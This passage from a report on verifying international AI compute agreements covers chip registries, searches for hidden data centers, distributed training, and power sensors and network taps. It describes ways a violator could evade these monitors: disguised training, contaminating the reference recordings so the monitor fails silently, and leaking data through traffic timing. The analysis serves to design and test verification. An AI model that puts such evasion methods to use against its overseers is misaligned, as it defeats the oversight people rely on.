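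Both schemes would give a treaty's verifier useful practice, but they are one-sided. The quoted text of the bill covers chips that go abroad, while an agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover chips in American data centers. China would also have little reason to trust records kept by an American company for the American government. Beijing had already denounced the chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

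### How complete the count is

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from Epoch AI's data that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

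The paper calls these chips, but the total may not be a count of physical chips, because Epoch AI usually gives such totals in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. One new chip can equal several H100s, so the number of physical chips could be quite different. A registry would have to count physical chips, while a limit on training depends on computing power. The total has also grown since then, because manufacturers have kept selling chips.

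Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch had identified the buildings that house only about three million chips, or 15% of the total. It was looking for large sites and used public sources, so inspectors with access to company records should be able to locate many more. Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 chips, only about 0.5% of the total.

These gaps are large compared with the number of chips a violation would require. A cluster of a million H100s at 40% utilization would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours. It would be hard to gather that many in secret, but a cheater would need far fewer. A cluster of 10,000 is 0.05% of the total, so a registry would have to be 99.95% complete before the count alone could rule out a hidden cluster of that size. No current estimate comes close to that, so a registry needs to be combined with searches for undeclared data centers.

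### Chips made in China

A registry that begins at TSMC misses every chip made elsewhere. The Chinese company Huawei designs Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes them with older equipment instead of ASML's EUV machines. Huawei also announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use its own high-bandwidth memory, so they would not need the three foreign memory makers either. Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so outsiders must estimate. If China's output were 1% of the 20.2 million, it would fill twenty sites of 10,000 chips, and none of those chips would appear in foreign suppliers' records.

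This is the main weakness of control through foreign suppliers, who can neither count these chips nor refuse to deliver them. Changes in export policy seem unlikely to help much. The US government decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, partly hoping to keep Chinese companies on American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the sales help Chinese developers in the short term but do not appear to have changed China's drive to build its own AI hardware. The Chinese government has itself been holding back imports. It had allowed in some H200s but had not approved large-scale purchases, which is why the 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

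The problem is smaller if China joins the agreement, because inspectors could then count wafers, memory and rejects at SMIC as they would at TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert production of frontier chips infeasible today and probably for some years, because the factories are large and complex. Their scheme would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. That is a reasonable rule among parties to an agreement, but it would do little to constrain a country that stays outside. They also do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

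### Chips sold before tracking began

Even if every chip factory in the world joined the registry tomorrow, the millions of chips already sold would remain outside it until someone declared or found them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new chips are under control, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, at the start. But a chip missing from the first declaration can stay hidden for years, because it has no registry entry and so no later sale, audit or unanswered message will reveal that it is missing.

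Verifiers would have to check the first declaration against old production and sales records, which companies did not keep for this purpose. Location checks could be added to some existing chips through new software or, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, a second processor installed beside them. Both methods require the owner to present the chip.

A hidden stockpile of chips becomes less competitive as new chips improve, but it could still be used to exceed a fixed limit. If a stockpile of H100s could exceed the limit today, it could still do so in five years, provided enough of the chips still worked. If the agreement also slowed the production of new chips, the old ones would stay competitive for longer.

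Smuggled chips make it even harder to get honest initial declarations. Even owners who intend to keep an AI agreement have a reason to hide these chips, because declaring them would mean admitting to a breach of US export controls. Negotiators would probably have to promise that owners could register such chips without penalty, and the US government might find that difficult.

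## Searching for undeclared data centers

A chip registry will have gaps, so a verifier also needs ways to find undeclared data centers. These sites use a lot of electricity, turn nearly all of it into heat, and need people to build and run them. Every search method relies on one of these traces. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as sites get smaller, yet two of the eight proposals they compared include no way to find hidden sites.

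### What satellite images show

The most visible sign of an AI data center is its cooling equipment, which usually stands beside the building or on its roof. From above, a cooling unit looks like a box with fans on top. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its public catalog of AI data centers, also lists rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation as signs. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has loading areas around its edges instead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts need images with a resolution of at least 50 centimeters to identify most of these features, and sharper ones to make out the fans on smaller units.

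The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how much power a site uses. Epoch AI counts the units and measures their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. For a Google building in Omaha, this gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Most estimates are rougher, and about 80% should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first calculated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

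According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images show little about a site's power use or the number and type of its chips. Epoch's results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power. Their objection still holds for chips, because Epoch usually infers the type from what the site's owner has been buying, and nobody would have that information about an undeclared site.

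Epoch AI's catalog of data centers started with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By late November 2026, it listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of power for computing equipment. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46% of AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

This result is impressive for a small group using public sources, but it is a poor guide to how well a search for secret sites would go. Epoch usually learns of a site from an announcement, a news story or a database, then looks for it in images. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch's staff looked over one county there and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch has also found sites by accident, including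 Amazon and Microsoft ones it noticed while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio. Searching without a tip costs much more. Commercial images cost at least $15 per square kilometer, so a single pass over a country the size of China would cost more than $140 million.

Some large data centers are hard to recognize even though nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as operators pack chips more densely. It also warns that sites under 100 MW, many of which it has not cataloged, could add up to a significant amount of compute.

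Infrared images may help find data centers that look like ordinary buildings. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because the heat from large numbers of chips is difficult to mask. Drones and planes can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but a state can close its airspace to them, whereas satellites need no permission. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agreement could protect satellites from interference, as the START nuclear treaties did.

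### How small a site can be and still stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of four sizes. In the table, the largest site's power includes an estimate by Scher and Thiergart, and the count of data centers above 100 MW comes from Sastry and colleagues.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers worldwide with at least that much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | About 140 in 2023 |
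| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs them but fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual in overhead images.

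A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chillers used on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter container, and its air-conditioning units are of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings. The counts in the table understate how hard it is to find small sites, because an inspector would have to distinguish them from these other buildings as well as from ordinary data centers.

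Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a site is deliberately hidden, detection is also doubtful between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule it out. Perhaps a million chips are untraced, and that number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

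There is little direct evidence for the 10 MW line. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are too few to establish much, since a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

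False alarms matter too when a program has to search a whole country. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, and a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give inspectors 5,900 buildings to check that had no undeclared data center.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis. They add that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities not described in public research. The figure also measures power rather than compute, so it corresponds to more compute as chips become more efficient. At Colossus 2, the site with the most compute in Epoch's catalog, 10 MW of computing equipment already supplies nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents.

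Searching for buildings works much better if the agreement sets a high compute limit than if it sets a low one. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, is right at the 10 MW line. A violator willing to take longer could use fewer chips and stay below it. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 chips, and a single site of that size would be difficult to hide.

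### Electricity records

A data center in an ordinary-looking building may still stand out by its electricity use. AI chips run day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing time, so a verifier with access to a utility's records could look for customers whose consumption is both high and steady. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is a weak test on its own. A 10 MW data center uses power much like a smelter, a large hospital or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified, and a 100 kW data center is hard to tell apart from the many mid-size commercial customers.

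Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic, even about much smaller sites. The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100s, the most that a draft treaty from MIRI would allow without registration. With cooling, it draws about 26 kW, or 20 times as much as an average American household. That would stand out on a residential meter, but consumption alone would not reveal the site on a commercial meter, because about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW.

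Parshall therefore also uses the load factor, a customer's average consumption divided by its peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while AI chips running around the clock have one close to 1. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

This largely settles the disagreement. Many buildings use as much power as a small data center, but few use it as evenly. If the rate in the sample held for all roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, about 3,700 would look suspicious, and inspectors could visit every one. However, the sample was not representative, and a model of the national building stock gives a number below ten.

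Utilities already look for suspicious electricity use. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what the 16-chip site would use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this power went to about 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kW each. The province's utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on its customers' meters, looked for the source of any difference, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

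A small cluster is much harder to notice if it shares a meter with a larger customer. Parshall does not expect electricity data to reveal such clusters, and instead calculates how many places inspectors would have to visit at random. If they visit a fraction f of all the possible places and a violator is using n of them, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Parshall estimates that a two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 of the 16-chip clusters, and that the United States has about 235,000 places that could hide one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster during the run, inspectors would need to visit about 2.3% of these places over the two years, or fewer than 3,000 a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would require fewer than 300 visits a year because it uses ten times as many clusters. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, with 13 clusters, inspectors would need to make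 about 24,000 visits a year. Less favorable assumptions about where clusters could be raise the three annual figures to about 6,700, 800 and 40,000, respectively. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

These numbers hold only if an inspector who visits the right place always finds the chips. The method also depends on honest electricity records, and Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. It therefore suits a government checking companies on its own territory. A state looking for a rival's secret data center would have to rely on records the rival controls, unless its spies could obtain better ones.

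### People who know about a violation

A data center stays secret only if the people who know about it keep quiet, and Baker and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this. Whistleblower programs encourage staff to report violations, for example by offering anonymity or rewards. Staff may also unintentionally reveal a violation in interviews, because it is hard for a group to tell the same lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept communications without the other state's cooperation.

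All three need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart judge that human intelligence could be ready in less than a year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues recount that three people who reported Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money received $83 million after the bank agreed to a $415 million settlement. International inspectors have also relied on informants, and Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

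How well these methods would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose that 300 people know, about as many as OpenAI credited for GPT-4, and that each independently has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in time. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

If only 30 people know, the chance that someone talks falls to 14%. It falls by the same amount if 300 people still know but each is ten times less likely to talk. These percentages are invented, and in a real project people's decisions would not be independent, since the same fear or patriotism could keep everyone silent. A violator would try to keep the group small and vet its members carefully.

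A state could also stop its citizens from contacting the verifier. Both Baker and colleagues and Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person meetings between inspectors and staff, so that every employee has a chance to speak. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list to protect trade secrets. They say better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) does list lie detection research among its options, along with sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project.

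AI may reduce the number of human sources, since a project needs fewer engineers when AI systems do more of the research and programming. Baker and colleagues expect that a project would still need some people to lead it and to build and maintain its data centers. They also suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

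Finding a secret AI project may be harder than finding a secret weapons program, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, because research needs relatively few chips, and chips are the hardest input to hide. Large training runs are easier to detect because they require buying and installing many chips. Banks already report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, and Wasil and colleagues propose that banks also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware.

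Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to the human sources, because a determined state could hide a site from satellites. But hiding it usually requires more construction work, and therefore more contractors who might reveal it.

### Training spread over many small sites

So far, a violator has mostly needed one large site. In ordinary training, the chips exchange model updates after every small step. This requires very fast connections, which is the main reason developers put the chips in one building. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites communicate far less, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

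*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind published as of May 2026. The run trained a language model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips, for a total of roughly 360 H100-equivalents. The sites alternated between 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. An earlier distributed run, INTELLECT-1, reached about 82% with a model one-seventh the size.

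The result was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center and released in 2023. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of 10²⁵. The run shows that the method works, but at a scale well below most proposed limits.

Distributed training is inefficient mainly because copies of a model that train separately diverge, and combining their changes wastes some of the progress each has made. Waiting for updates is a smaller source of inefficiency. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated runs on clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents with household-grade internet connections. In the simulation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 2.7 times as long as on the same chips in one building and cost about three times as much.

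The cost of training across small clusters rises steeply with the amount of compute. Rahman estimates that a developer would need $1.6 million of hardware to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion, over a hundred times more, for 10²⁶. The 10²⁶ FLOP model would be only about as good as one trained in a single data center with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, partly because small clusters cannot hold a model of the ideal size.

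These estimates are uncertain, because Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with up to 250 times as many. They also depend on assumptions about the network. Parshall's adapted version of the same simulator, which makes a different network assumption, found that a run of 10²⁶ would need 130 to 300 small clusters, while Rahman's version needs about 4,700.

Rahman lets these runs last up to two years, which would make little sense today. A slow training run loses its value if a later one, with better chips, better methods or more money, would overtake it. The longest run worth starting is roughly

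T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. Under an agreement that slowed all three, Rahman estimates it at about two years. An agreement that successfully slows AI would therefore give a small, hidden operation more time to finish, although it would also give informants and inspectors more time to discover it.

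The lower the limit on training compute, the more this undermines a search for large buildings. MIRI has proposed a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute of the Covenant run. At that limit, the search would contribute very little. At 10²⁵ FLOP, nobody has demonstrated distributed training on such small clusters, but a cost of $31 million would not deter a large company or a state. At 10²⁶ FLOP and above, very small clusters become so expensive that a violator would have a strong reason to use bigger sites.

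Bigger sites are easier to find, but many would still be below the 10 MW line. Rahman notes that the costs rise much more slowly when each site can hold more chips. Electricity records may be more useful than satellite images for finding sites of this intermediate size. Parshall estimates that a site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW, and that fewer than a thousand places in the United States use enough power for such a load to go unnoticed.

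*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Rahman thinks a verifier could still keep up by relying less on detecting buildings and more on a chip registry, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. A distributed run wastes compute, so it needs more chips, and they are harder to keep out of a registry. It also needs people in many places to install and repair equipment, and any of them might report it.

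Methods for finding undeclared data centers work better against companies than against states. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private violators but of low effectiveness against a government, and rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private violators and moderately effective against a government. Rival states would also carry out few inspections of each other. By Rahman's account, the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear sites between 2011 and 2022, while Parshall's random searches would often take thousands of inspections. With so few visits, inspectors would need a good idea of where to look before they went, from missing chips, an informant or an intelligence agency.

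## Measuring chip activity from outside

Inspectors who have found a data center and counted its chips still have to check the operator's reports of how the chips are used. One way is to use instruments outside the chips, because a chip must draw electric current to compute, and thousands of chips must exchange data to train a model together. An analog sensor measures the current or another physical quantity, and a network tap copies the data passing through a cable.

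Inspectors could fit both devices to chips already in use, which matters because companies have sold millions of chips that weren't designed for monitoring. Neither side would have to trust the chips' maker. An agreement between the United States and China would cover chips from both Nvidia and Huawei, and each government would have reason to doubt data reported by the other country's chips. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with security features built into chips, and think outside devices could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. Both sides would still have to trust the instruments, but a device that only measures or copies a signal is much simpler than an AI chip, so it is easier to inspect.

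More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods in May 2026 at a workshop on the Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD), which the research group FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety. According to the organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports from trusted hardware inside an operator's data center are probably not enough by themselves when the operator is a state. Outside measurements are likely to withstand some kinds of manipulation better. Analog sensors produce noisy, coarse data, which can be an advantage between rival states because coarse data reveals fewer commercial secrets.

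### What the current shows

The current a chip draws rises and falls with its workload. In training, the chip processes a batch of examples, calculates how each of the model's weights should change, updates the weights and starts again. In inference, it first processes the prompt ("prefill") and then generates the answer one token at a time ("decode"). An idle chip does very little. Each activity produces its own pattern of current, which a sensor can detect without access to the model or the data.

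Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured these rhythms on an Nvidia H200, the H100's successor. They clamped a probe around the chip's power cable to pick up the magnetic field of the current. They recorded 17 AI models doing inference and three kinds of training, along with an idle chip and a range of non-AI programs. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that a classifier trained on labelled recordings could then tell training from everything else with 97% accuracy, even for families of models it had not seen.

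This approach is limited because a verifier can only supply examples of disguises it has thought of. The classifier caught only 48% to 88% of one kind of disguised training that was missing from its examples. A second test, which looks for each update of the model's weights, brought detection back to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar pattern using readings that chips report about themselves. Their classifier was 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but its detection rate fell to 43% against one disguise.

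Scher and Thiergart described an alternative that needs no examples of prohibited work. The verifier first records the operator's chips doing permitted work, and later flags any signal that departs from those recordings. This makes cheating harder than it is with the classifier, because hidden training would have to closely resemble the declared work, not just look unlike training.

### Kimpson's experiment

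Kimpson tested this alternative and found no earlier test of it that used sensors outside the chip. The test used one H200 with a current probe on its power supply. Decode, prefill and idle time counted as permitted, and all training counted as prohibited. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including undisguised training and five kinds of disguised training.

The detector cuts the signal into five-second windows and reduces each to 25 numbers that describe its rhythm but not its overall strength. It is trained only on permitted work, using an isolation forest, which splits the windows at random into smaller and smaller groups until each window stands alone. A window unlike the others separates after a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of windows in separate recordings of permitted work. To avoid reacting to one odd window, the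 detector raises an alarm only when three out of five successive windows are above the threshold.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including the disguised training. Kimpson then ran it continuously over one day of recordings, in which 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, were hidden among declared inference. It detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle. When Kimpson made the threshold or the alarm rule stricter or looser, the detector still caught every episode and raised at most a handful of false alarms.

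These results are excellent, but the test conditions were easy. Every AI workload on the chip used the same small model, with 168 million weights. Covenant-72B, the language model from the distributed training run in the previous section, is more than 400 times as large, and a model of that size has to run on several chips. The continuous test included only one of the five disguises. Kimpson also did not test an operator who studies the detector and adjusts the disguise to it, as a state would. A classifier trained on labelled examples from the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, so the new method's main advantage is that it needs no such examples.

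The experiment fits an agreement that lets a data center run models but not train them. Many proposed agreements would instead allow training below a compute threshold, and the rhythm of one chip's current does not show whether the chip is part of a small training run or a huge one. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, since the model spends much of that stage generating attempts at tasks, which is inference.

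Sensors could still help a verifier account for chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose measuring a data center's total work, for example with power meters, and comparing it with what the declared workloads should need. The verifier would have to predict how efficiently a declared workload runs and how much power it draws, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. The verifier would also need to re-run samples of the declared workloads to confirm that they are real.

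### Why the reference recording has to be honest

The detector can identify permitted work only by comparing activity with its reference, the recordings the verifier makes at the start. If the reference is missing some permitted work, the verifier will usually notice. For example, when Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

A monitor that fails silently is more dangerous than one that fails visibly. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the detector learns to treat training as normal. It later misses hidden training but, like a working monitor, raises no alarms during declared work. In one test, detection of one kind of disguised training fell to zero when training made up only about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When idle time was missing from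 the recordings the detector learned from but present in those used to set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

The verifier can look for such failures by running some training itself and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the one with the mistaken reference flagged 0.17% of it. But the test did not expose the reference with 5% contamination, because the monitor using it still caught more than 99% of undisguised training. The verifier would therefore have to include disguised training in the test.

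The verifier would also have to know for certain what the chips are running during the recordings. This is the same problem the sensors are meant to solve, but on a much smaller scale, since inspectors can supervise a few hours of recording more closely than months of operation. They would have to return whenever the operator introduced a new kind of permitted work. Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware, so the operator could not interfere. The recordings would then have to match other chips, which Kimpson's main results do not test because they come from a single chip.

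### False alarms across 100,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours is a low rate for one chip, but a large data center has a great many chips. If the same rate held for each of 100,000 chips, the monitors would raise

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour

or about 270,000 a day, and no inspection team could investigate that many.

A single false alarm gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is consistent with about 300 to 63,000 an hour across 100,000 chips, at 95% confidence. Even 300 an hour is about 7,000 a day. The true number could also be outside this range, since a real data center runs much more varied work than Kimpson's chip did.

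The verifier could avoid most of this burden by pooling the signals, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, a rate of 11,000 false alarms an hour would mean that about 30 of the 100,000 chips are flagged at any moment, and a rate of 63,000 would mean about 175. A hidden run on 10,000 chips would raise that number into the thousands. The verifier could therefore respond only when, say, 500 chips are flagged at once.

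That calculation assumes that false alarms on different chips are mostly independent. But a software update or a new model could change the current drawn by thousands of chips running permitted work within the same minute. The operator would have to declare such changes in advance, and inspectors would need a way to confirm them. It is unknown how often false alarms coincide, and finding out would require recordings from more than one chip.

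The verifier could also put sensors on only some of the chips. If a prohibited run uses a tenth of the chips, the chance that 50 randomly placed sensors include at least one of them is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

and those 50 sensors would raise only about six false alarms an hour. For a run on 1% of the chips, the verifier would need about 300 sensors for a 95% chance. Sampling fails if the operator knows which chips have sensors and can keep prohibited work away from them, so inspectors would have to move the sensors without warning or fit every chip with a housing that may or may not contain one.

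### Where network taps sit

Network taps can give a more detailed picture than measurements of electrical current. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an April 2026 analysis by Cankaya, explains that their use in an AI data center would depend on which cables they monitor. The cost estimates below are relative to the cost of the data center.

| Cables | What they carry | Proposed way to capture it | Estimated cost |
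|---|---|---|---|
| Between the data center and the outside world | Customers' requests, the model's answers, instructions from staff | All traffic | About 0.01% or less |
| Between the chips and storage | Training data, model weights, saved copies of partly trained models | All traffic, as short fingerprints | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Between the chips | Intermediate results of calculations | Random samples | 0.2% to 1.5% |

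The clearest sign of training is the exchange of gradients, the numbers that specify how each weight in the model should change. In a large run, groups of chips work on different examples and then combine their gradients, so this traffic spans the whole cluster. Chips that serve customers also exchange intermediate results, but only within the group that holds one copy of the model. Storage traffic also helps identify training, because a training run reads large amounts of data and regularly saves copies of the unfinished model.

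Taps between chips are the hardest to install. Over longer distances, data centers use optical fiber, and a simple splitter can divert some of the light without delaying the signal. Within a rack, they mostly use copper cables, which can't be split this way. Either the tap has to receive the signal and send it out again, or the maker of the network switches has to build in a connection for the verifier. Cankaya expects either solution to be expensive and to need at least a year of work before manufacturing can begin.

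This problem is growing because manufacturers keep connecting more chips with copper. One current Nvidia design links 72 chips in a rack, and a planned one links 576. Google's own AI chips come in groups of more than 9,000, and an entire frontier training run could take place inside one group, where taps placed only between groups would miss it. Cankaya therefore expects taps on storage and outside connections to become relatively more important.

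### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

A verifier could also use the difference in traffic between training and inference without reading any of the data. Scher and Thiergart explored limits on how much data can pass between groups of chips that would allow inference but prevent large-scale training. Such a limit reveals nothing about the operator's models or customers.

By Cankaya's figures, a standard unit of 256 H100s serving customers would produce about 385,000 tokens per second, based on data the Chinese company DeepSeek published about its own service. Including the formatting around each token, this output comes to 0.77 gigabits per second. A limit of 1 gigabit per second on each unit's connection would therefore leave enough room for inference.

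Training across several units would suffer badly. For a model with 72 billion weights, the gradients take up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending them once over that connection would take

144 × 8 / 1 ≈ 1,150 seconds

or 19 minutes, and ordinary training needs an exchange after every step, which typically lasts seconds. Each unit could still train a model by itself, but 256 H100s at 40% utilization would need about three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. In effect, the limit turns one large cluster into many small ones.

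Distributed training weakens this method, as it weakens the search for large buildings, because the units would need to exchange updates only occasionally. A bandwidth limit would make a prohibited run slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Inspectors would also have to make sure the units had no other connections.

### Checking traffic without reading it

No operator would let a rival copy its traffic, which can include model weights, customers' messages and research. Most designs therefore separate collecting the evidence from examining it:

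1. The tap reduces each piece of traffic to a hash, a short string that works like the cryptographic commitments described earlier. It sends the verifier only the hash and the time, and the operator keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator loads the matching data into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have secured. The cluster calculates the hashes again, so altered data would not match.
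4. The cluster checks whether the data fit the declared workload, and tells the verifier only the result.

Random checks are efficient because the number required does not depend on the amount of traffic. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). At the AViD workshop, Anjay Friedman of the think tank RAND led a discussion on how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely for this kind of sampling.

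The operator also needs to be sure that the tap does not leak secrets. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting an optical splitter on the line that carries the hashes to the verifier, so that the operator can see every bit that leaves and recalculate the hashes on its own machines. This removes the need for a processor that both sides trust, which would be very hard to produce because there are many ways to tamper with a chip during design and manufacturing.

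Their device monitors only the connection to the outside world. It cannot detect a prohibited training run, but it makes the results hard to get out of the building. The operator could try to hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in parts of it that normally carry no information, so the device also resends the data at its own pace and overwrites those parts. Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits per second could still get through. At that rate, sending out a model with 72 billion weights would take more than 300 years, but about a megabyte of text could leave every day, enough for a detailed research report. Cankaya considers the actual size of this leak, which has not been measured, the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the boundary are enough by themselves. Even a perfect tap would need guards or cameras, because someone could carry data out on a disk.

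This scheme works less well for traffic between chips. There is too much of it for the operator to store, so the operator would have to recreate the data when the verifier asks for them. Repeating an AI calculation often gives slightly different numbers, and even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. The taps could instead store a few samples of the data, but they would then hold some of the operator's secrets.

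### Prototypes and missing parts

Stock exchanges already use similar taps, because regulators need complete records of what traders do and when. The German stock exchange has disclosed that it uses dozens of them, and Cankaya estimates that the hardware for one tap costs less than $10,000. Like traders, the operator of an AI data center may want to hide what it does, but unlike them, it controls the building where the taps would be and may have a state's resources.

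Taps for AI data centers are at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for their device and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, describes plans for small demonstrations of taps and trusted clusters using off-the-shelf parts, though researchers had not yet settled which parts to use when it was written. Researchers also need a way to confirm, from the traffic between chips, that a cluster ran only what its operator declared, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

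Amodo Design, an engineering company, is involved in much of this work. It hosted the H200s for both of the current experiments, and its engineers advised Cankaya on taps and began their own research. At the time of the AViD workshop, Amodo, RAND and another company, Lucid Computing, were hiring people to prototype verification systems. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (TIME, August 2026) describes the people working on the technology as "a small group of engineers".

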